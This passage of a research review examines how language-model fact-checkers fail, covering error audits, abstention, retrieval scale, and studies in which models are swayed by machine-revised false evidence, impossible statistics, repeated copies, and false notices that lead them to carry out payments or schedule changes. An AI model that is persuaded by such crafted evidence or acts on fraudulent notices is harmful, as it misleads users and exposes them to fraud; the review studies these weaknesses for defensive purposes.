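| "Not enough information" claims labelled correctly (of 45) | 33 | 38 |
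| Share of decisive verdicts that were correct | 75% | 81% |
| Decisive verdicts without gold evidence | 43 | 21 |

The larger model was better at abstaining when it lacked evidence, but it also abstained on 59 of the 105 supported claims. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that the models differed in how readily they decided, and that neither distinguished having enough evidence from lacking it. In Joren and colleagues' study, by contrast, the larger models tended to answer and the smaller ones often abstained even with sufficient evidence. Size alone therefore doesn't predict which error a model will make. Pavlíček and colleagues' setup may have favoured the 9B model, because they had developed the prompt with it. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning.

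### An audit from search to verdict

An abstention doesn't always come from the model. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček and colleagues recorded the passages that a fact-checking system found, the ones it passed to the verifier, the verifier's reply and the final verdict. The system, which used Qwen 3.5 9B, checked 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to defeat automated systems. The team had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so its accuracy on new claims could differ.

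They first made the search easy. The FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims shared small collections of 46 and 52 passages, taken from the gold evidence. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own collection, which contained only the annotators' questions and answers. A single search gave the verifier the complete gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, and the verifier had the complete gold evidence for 56 of these.

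Needless abstention was the most common of these errors. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, and for 33 of them the gold evidence was complete. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, it judged the claim supported or refuted, but the system's checking rules overturned its verdict.

The model's reply contained a verdict, its reasoning, and a mark for each passage to show whether the passage supported or refuted the claim. The program then applied four rules:

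1. A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage that the model marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
2. A verdict of supported needs the model to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
3. If the model marked passages on both sides, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
4. If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

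If a verdict broke a rule, the program replaced it with "not enough information".

A FEVER claim about Labor Day shows why a rule might be needed. The claim was that the holiday is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity, and the search returned a sentence stating that it honours those contributions. The model concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The first rule detected the contradiction but could only change the verdict to an abstention, which was also wrong. A rule that took the verdict from the model's own marks would have given the right answer.

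The table shows what happened with all 33 claims.

| Source of the abstention | What happened | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The verdict field contradicted the reasoning | 5 |
| Rules | The verdict was right, but no passage had a matching mark | 3 |
| Rules | The check on reported statements withheld the verdict | 8 |
| Rules | The model declared a conflict without clear passages on both sides | 2 |
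| Model | It didn't treat a different property as a refutation | 5 |
| Model | It didn't resolve an unusual phrase | 2 |
| Model | It didn't accept a satirical or fabricated origin as a refutation | 4 |
| Model | It didn't do a calculation or make an evaluation | 4 |

The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies. The finer categories are less certain, because Anthropic's Claude proposed them after the fact and no independent reader checked them. They suggest that the model often applied a stricter standard than the annotators did, as with the science-fiction film. Other cases look more like plain failures. For example, the model had two counts but didn't divide one by the other to check a percentage, and it treated "started living" as too ambiguous to mean "was born".

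### What the checking rules cost

Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They removed ten correct verdicts and turned five wrong ones into correct abstentions. The other nine were wrong before and after. Most of the damage was on AVeriTeC, where correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65 out of 100. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66 on the same claims.

The check on reported statements caused most of the harm by blocking ten verdicts, seven of them correct. One of the claims was "35% of revenue goes to states", which triggered the check because the program mistook "states" for a verb. This bug is ordinary and easy to fix, but the accuracy score did not reveal it because the result looked like a model that abstained too often.

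Rules for judging whether evidence is enough can be too lenient or too strict. In their other study, Pavlíček and colleagues had some models propose quotations for or against a claim and another model judge what each quotation showed. A program then derived the verdict. For the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economic output, the passages gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. The models agreed that these figures refuted the claim, but the program blocked the verdict because the claim didn't state a period for the comparison.

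The same procedure accepted a much worse verdict. With the gold evidence removed, it refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, citing a passage from an unrelated story about a prank website called React 365. The program confirmed that the quotation was genuine but couldn't detect that the passage was about something else.

These results don't show that a fact-checker should drop its rules, because label accuracy doesn't measure whether a verdict can be traced to its evidence. A reader can't do much with a correct verdict that has no identifiable evidence behind it. A developer can record the verdict before and after each rule is applied to see how much accuracy is lost in making verdicts traceable.

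### Ten models with the same passages

To see whether the 9B model was unusual, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten open models from eight families the same passages for each of the 293 claims. All ten sometimes abstained, apparently needlessly, by answering "not enough information" on claims labelled supported or refuted. Of the 215 such claims, Qwen 3.5 9B abstained on the fewest (17) and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B on the most (82). The largest model, Qwen 3.5 122B, abstained on 28.

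There were 476 such abstentions in total, and the rules caused only 85 of them. For seven of the ten models, the rules removed more correct verdicts than they added, with net effects across all ten ranging from a gain of four to a loss of 15. The model that lost 15 often reported that the evidence covered too little of the claim even when its verdict was right. So how many correct verdicts a rule removes depends partly on how reliably the model fills in the fields that the rule checks.

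Eight of the ten models also sometimes repeated the Labor Day error, giving a decisive verdict that contradicted every passage they had marked with confidence. In 19 of these 27 cases, the marks pointed to the correct label, so taking the verdict from the marks would usually have helped.

Nobody checked whether the passages in this comparison were sufficient, so some of the abstentions may be right. They cluster on particular claims. Of the 215 claims, 76 had no abstentions, while 26 had abstentions from at least seven models. Those 26 may have incomplete passages or lenient labels, or they may be hard for all these models.

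A model's verdicts can also change when the same test is repeated. Pavlíček and colleagues ran the main test with the small collections twice, using identical requests and settings meant to make the output repeatable. The 9B model still changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. Eleven of the changes turned a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right, but these nearly cancelled out, so accuracy on each dataset changed by only one claim. The server's reuse of stored calculations from earlier requests may have caused the changes, but the researchers didn't confirm this. A difference of a few points between two methods on a hundred claims is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

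### From small collections to full ones

The researchers then had the system check the same claims against much larger collections. For the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, it searched a complete copy of Wikipedia, split into 20.8 million passages. Each of the 100 AVeriTeC claims had its own archive of web pages, and together these archives held 55 million passages. The table shows how many claims the system labelled correctly after a single search.

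| Claims | Total | Small collection | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 66 | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information | 34 | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 62 | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information | 31 | 25 | 8 |
| AVeriTeC, supported | 21 | 17 | 14 |
| AVeriTeC, refuted | 66 | 42 | 20 |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the system did just as well as before on claims that the evidence settles. Nearly all the loss came from claims on which it should have abstained. On FEVER, correct abstentions fell from 24 of 34 to 6, a much larger change than the variation between repeated runs. The verifier had abstained needlessly when it was given complete evidence, but now it seemed to decide too soon.

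Abstaining had been easy with the small collections because they often contained nothing about the claim's subject. This was true for 39 of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", and the system got only one of those wrong. For the other 26, the collections contained evidence about a related claim, and the system got 15 wrong. The full Wikipedia has pages about nearly every subject, so the search could return related text for almost any claim. When the system searched the full Wikipedia, it got 51 of the 65 wrong.

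Qiu and colleagues show that a model can learn to recognise missing evidence without learning to recognise insufficient evidence. They trained a classifier, DeBERTa, on scientific claims, with an empty placeholder as the evidence for every claim labelled "not enough information". It then identified every placeholder but recognised none of 54 cases in which the passage was related to the claim but insufficient. Replacing the placeholders with unrelated passages in training raised the share of these cases it recognised to about 22%, and using a mixture of five kinds of insufficient evidence raised it to about 92%.

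This doesn't fully explain the failures of Qwen 3.5 9B, which had no such training for the audit. Without extra training, the older Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of Qiu and colleagues' 54 cases, partly because it used the label "not enough information" too often. After training on placeholders, it recognised about 1%. A model's ability to abstain when given related passages can therefore depend heavily on its training examples. DRUID showed that real searches often return passages that don't settle the claim, so this ability matters in practice.

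Some of the new verdicts may also be right. FEVER's regular annotators missed more than a quarter of the usable sentences in Wikipedia, so the full search could have found decisive evidence that they overlooked. Of the 51 errors, 48 were verdicts of supported or refuted, and Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether the passages justified them. Agreement with the labels clearly fell, from 24 to 6, but it is unknown how many verdicts lacked adequate evidence.

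On AVeriTeC, by contrast, most of the loss was on refuted claims. The small and full collections differed in the form of the evidence as well as the amount. The verifier received annotators' written answers from the small collections, some of which included the fact-checker's conclusion, and extracts from web pages from the full ones. For 60 of the 99 claims with cited pages, the archives also lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited. The verifier received all the cited pages for only six claims, although other pages may sometimes have been enough.

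### Why more searching didn't help

Pavlíček and colleagues used the full collections to test three ways of searching again for evidence that a single search might miss. In the *gate*, the model judged whether the passages were sufficient and, if not, chose what to search for next. In the *ledger*, it wrote up to three questions about the claim and searched for the answer to each. In the *agent*, it chose its own searches and decided which passages to read. The table compares the accuracy of these methods with that of two runs of the single search.

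| Method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | About 1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Single search, repeated | About 1 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Gate | 2.3–2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Ledger | 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Agent | 7.7–10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

With the small collections, the single search had scored 81.0%, 74.2% and 65.0%. None of the three methods came close to recovering that loss, and on both Wikipedia datasets the agent scored the same as the repeated single search.

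On Wikipedia, the main reason is that the loss didn't come from missing evidence. The system labelled 101 of the 128 supported and refuted claims correctly with either collection, but it made fewer correct abstentions. If Wikipedia doesn't settle a claim, searching it again can't supply the answer, so the verifier has to detect that the passages are insufficient. The gate depends on the same judgment, because it triggers another search only if the model flags something as missing.

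The single search failed to deliver complete gold evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, although Wikipedia contained it. The ledger changed what the verifier read for about four claims in five, but it completed the evidence for only five of the 19 and lost it for two other claims. The agent came across complete evidence for 98 Wikipedia claims but delivered it for only 85, compared with 109 for the single search. On AVeriTeC, neither the gate nor the ledger increased the number of claims for which all the cited pages reached the verifier.

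The gate did slightly better in a more stable rerun, in which the server kept the model loaded throughout. It corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, a gain of one to four points on each dataset, but it used more than twice as many model calls. The team tested the agent on a larger set of 714 previously unused Wikipedia claims. The agent scored 54.2%, compared with 55.7% for the single search, and the statistical uncertainty allows for a gain of at most about two points. The team hasn't run a similar test of the agent's lead on AVeriTeC. All the search methods ran on the 9B model, and a stronger model might write better queries or keep more of the useful passages it finds.

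## Trust in false, weak or repeated evidence

A verifier that accepts a false passage, such as the one that places Queen in Sydney, fails the truth standard even if it reads the passage correctly. If it can't check the claim elsewhere, it can avoid this error only by judging how far to trust the passage. The persistence rates described earlier don't show which features of false evidence models respond to.

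A careful reader considers who wrote a passage, how the writer reached the conclusion, whether other passages independently confirm it, and whether it is plausible. Researchers have tested all four cues, mostly with artificial evidence.

### Evidence revised until it looks plausible

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into 4,800 false claims at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims contradict well-known facts, while hard ones stay close to the article but distort its conclusion. GPT-4.1 then drafted supporting evidence for each claim and revised it over several rounds to remove obvious errors. Other models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The table shows their average ratings of the hard claims.

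| Model | No evidence | First-draft evidence | Evidence after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

First drafts of the false evidence hardly changed the models' belief ratings, and sometimes lowered them. Revised evidence moved every model from disbelief to belief. Wan and colleagues report an average rating increase of 93.0%, though percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. GPT-5's rating rose from about a quarter of the way up the scale to about three quarters. Step-by-step reasoning made Qwen-turbo more credulous, possibly because such reasoning builds on the premises it is given and the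 false evidence was internally consistent.

It isn't clear how much of this is a mistake by the models. Human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible, and a reader without the original article would have had trouble refuting a hard claim. Becoming more confident after reading credible evidence is usually sensible. The models failed more clearly on the easy claims, which they had good reason to reject. GPT-5's average rating of those claims rose from 1.19 to 2.86, just short of the midpoint. All 4,800 claims are false, so the experiment can't show whether genuine evidence would have moved the models more.

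As a defence, Wan and colleagues had a second model describe the intent behind the evidence, then placed that description before the evidence as a warning. This lowered belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9% on average. The warnings worked best when they were written by GPT-4.1, which had also written the evidence. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them, the average reduction was only 11.0%.

A warning that lowered models' belief in all claims would also lower their belief in false ones. To show that a model can detect deceptive intent, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the evidence as supporting or opposing the claim, and it classified about 99% as supporting. This doesn't show that a model can recognise deception, because honest evidence for a true claim also supports that claim.

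### Impossible statistics

A reader can sometimes reject evidence because the method could not have produced the result. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this with workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source, an analyst in the business examples, described a sound method, and the researchers varied the accompanying statistics. In one case, the analyst reported a customer retention rate with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%, from a sample of 2,400. A sample of that size would normally give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, not 0.06.

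The researchers measured the analyst's pull on the model's final estimate:

Pull = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

The pull is (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*), where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources. A pull of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. In one thread, the other sources put retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval looked suspiciously narrow, but still gave the analysis a lot of weight and settled on 52% to 55%. The midpoint of that range gives a pull of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.86.

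When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the description of the method moved the models further toward the analyst's view. Adding impossible statistics had about 74% of that effect, averaged over six models and three subjects.

Yet the models could often find the flaw when they reviewed the analyst's claim by itself. All six criticised every claim they reviewed this way, including the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted only the reviews that named the specific error. For two of the models, the table compares how well they found the flaw with how much the analyst influenced them in the threads. Influence is the analyst's share of the four sources' total effect on the estimate, so 25% would mean equal weight. This measure also covers threads in which some sources agreed with the analyst, unlike the 74% figure.

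| Subject and model | Named the flaw in the claim alone | Influence, no statistics | Influence, valid statistics | Influence, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Customer retention, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Advertising returns, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Advertising returns, GPT-5.4 | 23% | 67% | 72% | 76% |
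| Disease prevalence, Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease prevalence, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

The overall figure of 74% therefore covers several problems. On advertising, the models mostly lacked the skill to find the error, which takes specialist knowledge of a statistical test. On disease prevalence, Opus 4.5 had the skill and apparently didn't use it. On retention, both models gave the impossible statistics almost no credit, but they trusted the analyst as much as if there had been no statistics. A careful reader would trust an analyst less after seeing an impossible number.

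One explanation is that models check the numbers only when the task requires it. Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. When the model read the claim alone, the probes usually told valid statistics from impossible ones, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88 (0.5 is chance). With four sources in the prompt, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The models still encoded whether the method sounded appropriate. Pradhan and Goley suggest that training teaches models to recognise the style of good analysis but seldom to check its numbers, because published statistics are nearly always consistent.

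That can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes endorsed the analyst even when they noticed the problem. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29.4% of its reasoning about retention, and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases.

Telling the models to think critically had little effect. Telling them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Opus 4.5 by 0.24 and that of valid ones by 0.05. For Sonnet 4.5, the reductions were 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones, so it became more suspicious of both. Opus 4.5's result looks partly selective, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces only blanket scepticism. GPT-5.4's result also looks partly selective when it was given a checklist of the exact errors to look for, which reduced the influence of impossible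 statistics by 0.22 and that of valid ones by 0.04. The same checklist made Qwen 32B trust both kinds more. Writing such a checklist requires knowing the errors in advance.

### The source's record and reputation

Models also differ in whether they use what they know about a source. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models two sources that disagreed about a fictional event. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers swapped the records, kept everything else the same, and measured how far the model's choices moved toward the source that now had the better record.

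| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, but if the sources differ only in their records, the better record is a good reason to choose that source. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B hardly used the records. Both could identify the better source when asked, so the problem wasn't comprehension. Instructions can change this in some models. When the prompt restated the facts and gave a rule for weighing them, the effect of the swap rose from 1.0 to 64.4 points for Qwen3.5-27B but stayed below one point for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

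A reader who doesn't know a source's record may judge it by its type. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the researchers attributed each table to an invented source. Because the models could know nothing about the subjects, any consistent preference had to come from the source.

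Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This ranking is a reasonable starting point, though a government can be wrong or have a motive to mislead. Adding the option "can't be answered" barely changed the ranking. Most models rarely chose that option, although nothing in the tables showed which version was right.

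### Repetition

The preference for official sources was weak. When two social media users gave the same table and a government agency gave a conflicting one, all 13 models switched to the social media version. Repeating one user's table had nearly the same effect, shifting preferences by about 30 points on average, compared with 34 for two users. Listing both users above a single copy of the table shifted them by only 6. The models seem to have responded mainly to seeing the text twice rather than to the number of people who gave it. Schuster and colleagues told the models to ignore simple repetition, which helped but usually didn't restore the original preference.

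Real searches often return repeated text. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. A fact-checker that retrieves five matching articles may therefore have only one independent source.

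They then showed models false claims about invented people, along with one or more short reports supporting each claim. The table gives the percentage of these claims that each model accepted as true. For the last column, they added a note that the three copies were reprints of one wire story.

| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies with note |
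|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 0 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 62 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 61 | 100 | 0 |

Accepting one of these claims can be reasonable, since the reports are the model's only evidence, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. But reading a copy shouldn't make a model much more confident, as it did with Llama 3.2 and phi4, even with the note. Llama 3.2 became more confident only when the copies came from different outlets. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, repeating a single source was enough, but those models had to choose between two conflicting tables.

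Gemini 2.5 Pro gave identical copies little extra weight but accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. It rejected every claim that carried the note, including true ones. It had accepted 64% of the false claims based on a single report, so its acceptance rate for false claims should have stayed near 64% if it had merely counted the copies as one source. It seems to have treated the note as a warning. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) reports a related side effect: an instruction to count copies only once can also reduce the weight given to evidence that isn't a copy.

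Removing the copies before the model sees them works better than a note. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed four models only one report from each group of copies, and the share of copied lies they accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points. The share of truths they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. But the text-matching software detected none of the copies that a language model had reworded.

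Rewording may even make repetition more effective. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web extracts supporting one side or the other. On a sample of 200 questions, each model received up to ten extracts that opposed its initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of one document. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

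| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Llama-3.1-70B found different documents more persuasive than the paraphrases when it saw only one or two extracts, but the paraphrases became more persuasive as the number of extracts grew. Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for agreement. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and its prose may be clearer than text taken from web pages. Most of that web text is also weak evidence according to Naphade's own labels. Paraphrasing each of the different documents as well would separate the two explanations.

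Repetition mattered less when models started with one document on each side. In that case, Llama-3.1-70B gave different documents more weight than paraphrases, but some smaller models still favoured the paraphrases.

Asking several models for a verdict doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed still accepted rumours more than half the time under a majority vote. A judge with access to the original material did no better. The agents' agreement added little because they all relied on the same unverified connection between facts.

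### Order and reasoning

The order of the passages can also affect the answer, even though it is unrelated to their quality. Naphade gave models one document on each side and found that they were more likely to keep their initial answer if the document supporting it came first, though the difference was only 3.5% for Llama-3.1-70B. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models did not consistently favour the report they read first. Changing the order of two reports, with the times of the events held fixed, moved the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 43.7 points, those of InternVL3.5-14B by 39.4 points in the opposite direction, and those of GPT-6 Sol by 0.2 points.

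Step-by-step reasoning didn't appear to correct for repetition and order in Naphade's study, where it changed the average probability of a "yes" answer by less than one percentage point. Naphade infers that the reasoning mostly justifies a conclusion the model has already reached. But the prompt asked for the reasoning after the answer, which makes that outcome likely. The study doesn't show what would happen if the model reasoned first.

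The models' explanations were also unreliable. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11% for guessing among about nine documents. A fact-checker that asks its verifier which source mattered most will therefore often get the wrong answer.

### Acting on a notice the model distrusts

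A model may judge false evidence correctly and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A simulated user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools. The table shows how often the models carried out the action, in per cent.

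| Model | False notices, no rating step | False notices, after rating | False notices rated 3 or lower | False notices, with warning | Legitimate notices | Legitimate notices, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 75 | 63 | 53 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91 | 83 | 73 | 79 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97 | 72 | 67 | 52 | 99 | 92 |
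| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48 | 29 | 27 | 7 | 89 | 48 |

Asking for a rating made the models safer, so a test that includes this step probably underestimates how often they would act without it. Even Gemini-3.6-Flash, the most cautious model, acted on 27% of the notices it had rated as untrustworthy. It refused every false request for payments or passwords but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, which it had given an average credibility rating of only 1.70. The model seems to have given more weight to the apparent danger of the action than to the credibility of the notice.

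The user's request explains part of this gap. The models acted on 67% of the notices they distrusted when the user requested the action, but on only 27% when the user forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately. An assistant that carries out an explicit request about a meeting room may be deferring to the user rather than trusting the notice. Kanaan and colleagues also didn't separate actions that came with a warning to the user from those that didn't. Still, a developer can't assume that a system that gives a notice a low credibility score won't act on it in a later step.

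A general warning about misinformation significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, but it also reduced legitimate ones. Gemini-3.6-Flash's legitimate actions fell by nearly half. Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly rejected true claims when told in a note that the reports came from one source.

### State propaganda and public chatbots

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that public chatbots mostly didn't repeat propaganda, despite what the results above might suggest. NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude,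 all with web access.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false story in about three quarters of cases. An answer counted as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct. In one case, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, outlets close to the Kremlin blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, every chatbot rejected the premise.

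In some answers, chatbots used the cues that the laboratory models neglected. Asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and allied accounts. But Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine, and a preference for established publications doesn't help a model that can't recognize an imitation. Meta AI did mention that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

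The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, DuckDuckGo's debunked fewer, and Bing's failed to debunk most of them. NPR also counted outright failures, in which an answer didn't challenge the false story at all or a search engine's first page had no relevant result that did. The summaries failed this way most often, followed by ordinary search results and then chatbots. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links.

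Other public tests have been less encouraging. Speakers at FDD's event *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (March 2026) discussed a test in which chatbots cited Russian propaganda more often when questions were more biased, and ChatGPT performed worst. The test counted citations, but a chatbot can cite propaganda to reject it. Full Fact's tests, described earlier, found major errors on claims that fact-checkers had not yet corrected.

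### Why laboratory and public tests differ

The most important difference is probably whether the model sees any opposing evidence. Wan and colleagues supplied only evidence for the false claim, as did Metales and colleagues in their tests with invented people. A chatbot with web search can find a correction, and Naphade's results suggest that even one opposing document makes repetition less persuasive. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

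Laboratory tests also remove information that a model could use to reject a false story. Metales and colleagues invented the people and outlets, and Naphade left out web addresses and dates. Models are less likely to accept false claims when they have relevant knowledge. Given three copies of a report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of false claims about invented people, but 16% of false claims that contradicted known facts.

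The effect of false evidence also depends on its quality. In Wan and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1's first drafts had almost no effect on the models, and much mass-produced propaganda may be no more convincing than those drafts. But propaganda written with more care could still persuade models. When Wan and colleagues applied the same revision process to evidence for misinformation that had already circulated, GPT-5's average belief rose from 1.65 to 3.14.

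The studies also tested different models, and many of the laboratory models are much smaller than those behind public chatbots. The difference in models can't explain everything, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 also did poorly in some of the laboratory tests.

The public results also offer only limited reassurance. About one answer in four failed to debunk a false story clearly, and 15 stories are a small sample. NPR chose stories that NewsGuard had already identified and investigated. A chatbot asked about a new rumour on an obscure subject, which several sites have copied and nobody has yet corrected, would be in much the same position as the models in the laboratory.

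## Methods that make verdicts follow the evidence

Researchers have tried to fix these failures by retraining the verifier, changing its prompt or how it picks its words, or adding a separate step before or after the verdict. Whether a change counts as a fix depends on the standard. Under the grounding standard, a better verifier bases its verdict on the sentence that moves Queen to Sydney, but under the truth standard it disregards that sentence.

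| Method | Where it acts | Standard it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Training with and without the evidence (REAL) | Training | Grounding |
| Stability-based arbitration | Choice between two finished verdicts | Truth |
| Context-aware decoding | Choice of each word | Grounding |
| Completeness checklist | Prompt | Grounding |
| Premise extraction | Separate steps before and after the answer | Grounding |
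| Entailment classifier | Separate check, reported in the prompt | Grounding |
| Search for the claim and its negation | Search | Truth |

### Training with the evidence removed

Training Llama-3.1-8B on claims that always came with their gold evidence made its verdicts less dependent on the evidence. The alternative that Deng and colleagues propose, REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), makes two training examples from each claim:

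1. The model receives the claim and the whole document. The correct output is the annotators' label and the gold sentences.
2. The model receives the same claim and document without the gold sentences. The correct output is "not enough information", with no citations.

Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

Loss = −log *P*(*l*\*, *E*\* | *c*, *S*) − log *P*(NEI, ∅ | *c*, *S* \ *E*\*)

*P* is the model's probability for the correct output, *l*\* is the right label, *E*\* is the gold evidence, and NEI stands for "not enough information". Each term is zero when *P* is 1 and grows as *P* falls. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to the right answer on the intact Queen document, but only 0.1 to abstaining once sentence 1 is removed. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41, nearly all of it from the second term. Ordinary training uses only the first term, so this model would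 have little left to learn from it.

The second example is correct only if the deletion removes everything that settles the claim. FEVER's annotators missed many usable sentences, and any left in the document would teach the model to abstain when it has good evidence. To reduce this problem, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct each pick the relevant sentences in every document. If at least two models picked a sentence, they added it to the gold evidence.

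The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's label accuracy and Immediate Sensitivity (IS), the share of accuracy lost after one deletion, both in per cent. All the training used FEVER, so the other three rows test whether the effect carries over to new subjects. "Extra sentences only" means training with the completed annotations but without the deletion examples.

| Test set | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, extra sentences only | Accuracy, REAL | IS, untrained | IS, ordinary training | IS, REAL |
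|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.08 | 96.18 | 96.06 | 95.66 | 43.79 | 10.75 | 99.06 |
| SciFact | 82.66 | 90.04 | 91.07 | 89.39 | 47.72 | 9.77 | 92.19 |
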